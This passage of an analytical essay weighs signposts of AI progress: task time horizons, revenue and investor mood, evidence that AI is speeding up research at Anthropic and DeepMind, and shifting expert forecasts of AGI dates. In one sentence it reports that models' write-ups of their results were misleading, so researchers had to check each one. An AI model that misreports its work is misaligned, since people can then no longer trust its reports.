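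*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which equal steps represent equal changes. A rising line could therefore reflect the choice of measure as much as the pace of progress. For example, ten more hours of horizon may be a large improvement or a very small one, whereas a dollar is the same unit at any battery price.

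This problem is less serious for AI research, because a company can measure how fast its own models improve and set a threshold in advance, such as Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress. Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research, and its technical summary for the Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached, according to FutureSearch. Meeting these thresholds would be evidence of progress in AI research, but would not show whether a law firm would want the same model.

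### The abilities AI still lacks

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI's main shortcoming was that it couldn't learn on the job. A new employee improves through months of feedback, while a model's internal connections normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can keep notes and reread them, but this is a poor substitute for practice. METR's testers were also new to their tasks, so the time horizon compares AI with new contractors rather than with employees who know the company.

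Reliability is a separate problem. Owen and Bye had to check every result their models reported because the write-ups were misleading. If checking takes as long as doing the work, an employer saves nothing, just as slow corrections made early dictation software pointless for fast typists.

Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents most clearly lacked judgement on open-ended tasks. They disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lack creativity, and others think the agents get stuck on an early idea and can't use feedback. The second problem might be easier to fix. Their own essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), says that more targeted training or better supporting software might help. One reader replied that this software, not the model, should budget time and decide when to stop. The repeat with different software counts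 against the software being the cause, but it covered only one paper.

The third signpost is whether another industry already supplies the missing part. This was partly true for mathematics, because a Microsoft researcher began the proof checker Lean in 2013, long before language models could write proofs, and mathematicians then spent years building its library. Automatic checks also suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. No comparable product can check whether a model has chosen a worthwhile research question. That may take months to become clear, and experts may still disagree.

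AI companies could create the missing feedback themselves, for example by paying experts to grade large amounts of open-ended work. They have far more money for this than speech researchers had in 2010. But outsiders cannot foresee it by looking at another industry's products, as they could with laptop batteries.

### Customers and investors

The evidence of paying customers is stronger for AI than it was for any of the historical cases before it arrived. More than a billion people use AI, although many pay nothing. OpenAI's finance chief said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, ten times its level two years earlier. In October 2026 Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's new personal agent in a month and a half.

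These customers are buying a lesser version of all three goals, since a programmer can benefit from AI that finishes half of a job. Their spending is therefore weak evidence about whether the full goals will be met. Doctors, for example, bought dictation software for years while progress on recognizing ordinary conversation stalled.

Investors have become more nervous. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. According to Reuters, investors worried about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data-centre construction. On 3 November, voters had sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Opponents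 complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution.

None of this yet tests the fourth signpost, which requires funding to continue after a target date is missed. The most relevant dates are still ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for instance, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. AI failed this test in the past, when governments and companies cut funding after the disappointments of the 1970s and late 1980s. Today's backers have more reason to keep funding AI, because they already have products to sell. Anthropic completed a stock-market listing this autumn that Romero calls the biggest in history.

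If the votes spread, they could matter more than the share prices. A company can usually build a data centre in another town, but delays and higher costs would slow the growth in computing power that has accompanied most AI progress.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Google DeepMind's AI also writes most of that company's production code, yet DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

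The strongest outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers, who had deep access to the company, concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

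Part of the acceleration could be a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's published points and finds that they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR rejects that there was only a jump, but a jump plus a smaller acceleration remains possible.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, a total of four requires three units from software, so software must improve three times as fast. Better software in turn comes from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter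 equally and the computing power is fixed, tripling the pace takes 3², or nine times, as much effective labour. The same assumptions give these figures:

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Boost to researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.63 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

Cotra estimates a boost of about 10, partly because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. But squaring even a modest range of speed-ups gives boosts anywhere from 2.6 to 25, so the agreement between the two numbers is weak support for either.

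Kapoor and Narayanan expect slower tasks to limit any such boost. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the work that AI can speed up, measured by the time it used to take, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does half of the work 100 times as fast, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work that fast, the project goes about nine times as fast. If Claude sped up only the 26% of work it led, Anthropic's work could go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A tenfold boost to labour would therefore require Claude to greatly speed up the other 74% as well, which is possible because people can use Claude in work they lead themselves.

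DeepMind's position has become less clear since October. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but the index covered earlier models, so both could be right if the effect appeared in the autumn. Another possibility is that Anthropic is ahead. AI is probably speeding up research substantially in at least one company, while people still choose most of the research directions.

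### How AI scores on the five signposts

The table applies the same standards as the one for the ten historical cases.

| Goal | Full-scale demonstration | Trend towards a threshold | Part from another industry | Money after missed dates | Customers for a lesser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most computer-based work | Partly | Partly | Partly | ? | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Partly | Partly | Partly | ? | Yes |
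| Full range of human abilities | No | No | No | ? | Yes |

The first two goals are marked "partly" in the third column because tools such as proof checkers and software tests give models feedback on some of the work but not on the open-ended part. The trend scores are the most debatable, because the time horizon is rising quickly but has no agreed threshold for office work, and Anthropic's threshold for research is about speed rather than full automation.

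The historical cases with scores most similar to AI's are dictation software in 1999, shortly before a long stall, and speech recognition in 2010, shortly before the stall ended. An observer could not have predicted from the signposts alone whether a stall or a breakthrough was coming. AI in 2026 differs from both in how fast its measured abilities are growing, though dictation software in 1999 had also been improving at a good rate.

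### The argument that organisations set the pace

In their November 2026 paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They reject what they see as the two usual responses to AI, which are to expect superintelligence to remake society and to defend existing institutions as if little needed to change.

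Kapoor and Narayanan take the possibility of automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a machine can verify and open-ended tasks, where progress is slower. If they are right, a model could prove theorems that no person can follow while companies still need people to decide what is worth doing. They also expect new bottlenecks to appear as old ones disappear. For example, few people foresaw how important energy supplies would become until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

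They therefore advise governments and other institutions to reform now, while the technology is spreading, and they call society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

The earlier histories support the view that ordinary use spreads slowly. Electric cars sell in large numbers but are still a small share of the cars on the road, and IPv6 spread slowly even though there was no technical obstacle. Before offices can hand over whole jobs to AI, they may have to change who checks work, who is liable for mistakes and which records a model may read. Software can spread faster than cars, as AI's billion users show, but people can ask a chatbot a question without their office having to reorganise.

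The argument that obstacles to adoption will slow AI's effects is weakest for AI research. A few companies do most of that research, they own the models, and their staff want to use them, so few of the usual obstacles apply. AI's use there depends mainly on whether it can do the work. If AI becomes as good at open-ended tasks as it is at verifiable ones, research inside those companies could speed up well before most other workplaces have changed.

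## Whether expected dates for human-level AI are receding or approaching

The remaining signpost is that experts stop moving their expected dates later. Most experts have stopped doing so for human-level AI. Researchers, forecasting sites and company leaders now give much earlier dates than they did in 2022, although many forecasters moved theirs later during 2025.

### Early promises

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human job by 1985 did not come true, nor did Marvin Minsky's 1967 prediction that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

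Later forecasters got a reputation for always saying that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* and found that both experts and non-experts most often chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead. If forecasters keep saying "twenty years", the expected date recedes by one year every year (a slope of 1), as in the joke that fusion power is always decades away.

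The same paper concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from anyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that conclusion to a spreadsheet mistake. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed, explaining that he had coded the data in one way and its meaning was then misunderstood.

A larger weakness of the dataset is that it consists mostly of public statements. People who announce a date in public give earlier ones than similar people who answer surveys, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Only six of the predictions were made before 1980. A survey that Donald Michie ran in the 1970s covered about ten times as many people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The field's reputation for early overconfidence therefore comes from a few prominent people. In the dataset, forecasters' ages and predicted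 waiting times were almost uncorrelated, which is evidence against the theory that forecasters choose dates they will live to see.

### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace has led the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. For the 2016 survey, her team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The team's main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked separately when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

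Respondents paired years with probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. The table shows the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. The later figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and its journal version.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Slope | Every occupation | Slope |
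|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | n/a | 2138 | n/a |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | −0.2 | 2164 | 4.3 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | −13 | 2116 | −48 |

For six years, the expected date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed, while the expected date for it to automate every occupation quickly moved further away. Both dates then moved much closer between two surveys about a year apart, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

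A slope measured over one year is useless for extrapolation. By the formula Y / (1 − s), a goal 24 years away (Y) with a slope (s) of −13 would arrive in 24/14, or 1.7 years, which would have been 2025. The slope over all seven years is −2, which gives 24/3, or 8 years, and a date of 2031. Even the 2031 date assumes researchers will keep revising their forecasts at the same pace, and they had barely revised them before 2022.

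Some of the change could come from differences in who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) avoided this problem by resurveying 2016 participants in 2019. Their forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The comparison shows no sign that researchers were becoming more optimistic before ChatGPT.

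Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, found an overall median date of 2040, two decades earlier than Grace's 2016 survey, though they asked about an easier goal, a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the surveys as a consistent shift toward earlier dates, but that is true only from 2022.

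The expected date also depends on how survey answers are combined, as Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. In one of Müller and Bostrom's groups, the median answer was 2048 but the mean was 2092. The mean was later because a few people named years many centuries away, and nobody could offset them by naming a year in the past.

The researchers' record on narrower questions is mixed. In 2016 they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but this had not happened when Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* was written.

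AI researchers' forecasts were far worse for mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the median respondent to the 2024 survey presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* expected AI to solve a long-standing problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 28 years before that date. AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November.

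### Why tasks and occupations differ by decades

In 2023, survey respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but only a 10% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. These two main survey questions should get almost the same answer. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The chance that they can do every occupation by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance that they can do every task.

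The occupation question asks what machines could do, and the task question tells respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The answers therefore should not differ because employers might wait decades before replacing people, though some respondents may have ignored the wording. Others may have read "every task" and pictured separate pieces of work like those in a benchmark, but read "every occupation" and pictured a surgeon or a judge, and the responsibility that comes with the job.

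In 2023, the gap between the answers to the two questions was 69 years, about five times the 13-year fall. Depending on the question, AI researchers expect machines to overtake people in the 2040s or in the next century. Their answers are better evidence of a change in direction than of a date, because both shifted to earlier dates in 2023.

### Forecasts that people keep updating

Surveys are infrequent, but users of the forecasting site Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time. In 2020 their median date for AGI was 50 years away. The median was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a median of 2033 in February 2026, two years later than the median a year earlier. Metaculus uses a four-part definition of AGI that 80,000 Hours considers poor.

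The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a narrower milestone that it calls the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026 the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median estimate for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in its next update.

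A third kind of forecast starts from computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, and got a median arrival date of 2053. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and gave 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that even 2043 now seems late.

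| Forecast | Period | Change in date | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AGI | 2020 to February 2025 | about 2070 to 2031 | about −8 |
| Metaculus, AGI | February 2025 to February 2026 | 2031 to 2033 | 2 |
| Cotra's model and Davidson's update | 2020 to 2023 | 2053 to 2043 | about −3 |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | three months to April 2026 | late 2029 to mid-2028 | about −6 |

In 2025 the Metaculus date receded twice as fast as the date in the fusion joke, which recedes by one year every year. FutureSearch compared well-known people's dates and found that most had moved earlier from 2023 to 2025. During 2025, however, Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Then everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.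 Checking the sixth signpost at the end of 2025 would therefore have given the opposite answer from checking it four months later.

Detailed forecasting models still depend on guesswork. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before.

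Small changes in the pace of doubling can shift a forecast by years. As a simplified example, suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take 4 × (1 + r + r² + … + r⁹) months, which is 40 months if r is 1, 26 months if r is 0.9, and 64 months if r is 1.1. The past record of the time horizon is too short and noisy to determine which value is right. METR's own model has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33, which makes it easier to understand but not necessarily more accurate.

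### Positions in autumn 2026

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, both said that autumn that AGI could arrive soon. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal in October that AGI was two to three years away. On 25 November, Digg reported Legg's forecast in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and two weeks later published a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil argued for a longer timeline.

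For comparison, the last row of the table gives the median from a panel of experts surveyed that spring, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the kinds of thinking people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
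| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Expert panel | AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 |

Hassabis now expects AGI sooner than he used to. He long said it was at least five to ten years away, as 程 (2026) recalls in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. By June 2026 he was saying three to five years, and four months later two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The middle of his range therefore moved from about mid-2030 to spring 2029. Kanchwala warns that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures.

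In a blog post at the end of 2011, Legg gave human-level AI a mean date of 2028, and his forecast has hardly changed in the fifteen years since. The sixth signpost is meant to detect this kind of stability, but one person's steady forecast is weak evidence, because among many forecasters some will keep the same date through luck or stubbornness.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its progress in mathematics. That inference depends on how much of the progress carries over to work that proof checkers can't grade. The expert panel answered in April and May, before most of the mathematical results, so its median of 2050 may already be out of date.

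Erdil's 2040 and Hassabis's 2029 could both be right, because a system could have every human cognitive ability years before anyone automates all work. But Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. Hassabis and Patel seem to expect much faster progress than he does, even allowing for the different definitions.

### What a falling date can show

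In the example of the 20-sided die, the expected date slips by a year every year as long as the forecaster learns nothing new. If the date instead stays fixed or moves earlier, forecasters must have seen something that encouraged them, though they may have misread it.

In speech recognition, expected dates stopped receding only after neural networks had ended the field's stagnation. Similarly, the expected dates in AI surveys stayed flat until 2022, then moved much earlier once the public was using ChatGPT. Earlier expected dates may therefore confirm that a breakthrough has happened without showing that the next one is near.

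People can also predict a date confidently shortly before missing it, as they did with driverless taxis. Critics see a similar pattern in AI companies' predictions. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Amodei predicted something much like AGI in two to three years, and twenty months later was still saying two to three years. His expected date had therefore receded as fast as time passed, a slope of 1. The comment compares this with Elon Musk's repeated promises of self-driving cars, and treats company leaders' dates as weak evidence.

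Company leaders have a motive to predict that human-level AI will arrive soon, since near dates help them attract investors and staff. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Financial interest could explain the difference, as could recruitment, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it. Company staff may also know more, as DeepMind's did about Go.

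Recent results support the companies more than the critics would expect. Todd scored forecasts against about 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same factor of one to three applied to Hassabis's forecast, AGI would arrive in two to nine years, or between 2028 and 2035. There is no strong reason to think it does, because nobody has yet been able to score these leaders' long-range forecasts of AGI.

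Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it seems. The AI Futures Project's original model relied on METR's time horizon, and many other forecasters watch the same chart. If that measurement is misleading, it will mislead them all at once. The group of forecasters can also change. In 2022, about 60 people joined a Metaculus question on AGI within a few days, increasing the number of forecasters by about 20%, just as the expected date fell. But people who reason well from the same public evidence should change their forecasts in the same direction, so similar shifts don't prove that they are copying each other.

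Changing definitions can make human-level AI look closer, when the definition is loose, or further away, when people demand more each time AI passes a test. The *State of AI Report 2026*, from the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition, as Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The report grades its past predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without a definition, its graders will have to decide afterwards what would have counted as AGI. 程 remarks that a rival's AGI had already arrived in September 2026, while Hassabis was still waiting for a system that could rediscover Einstein's theories from older knowledge.

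However, loose definitions can't explain the fall in Grace's surveys, because the question used the same definition in 2022 and 2023. They also can't explain why forecasts with precise numbers have recently been too cautious. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most of an expert panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

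Todd selected which forecasts to score, and 18 months is a short period. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Someone could therefore have been far too pessimistic about benchmarks and revenue but still be right that human-level AI is decades away.

By the standard used for the ten historical cases, AI scores "yes" on the sixth signpost, though 2025 was an exception. But those cases had too few usable forecasts to show how much the "yes" should raise anyone's estimate. Recent forecasts that proved too cautious are a better reason to take near dates seriously than the fall in expected dates.
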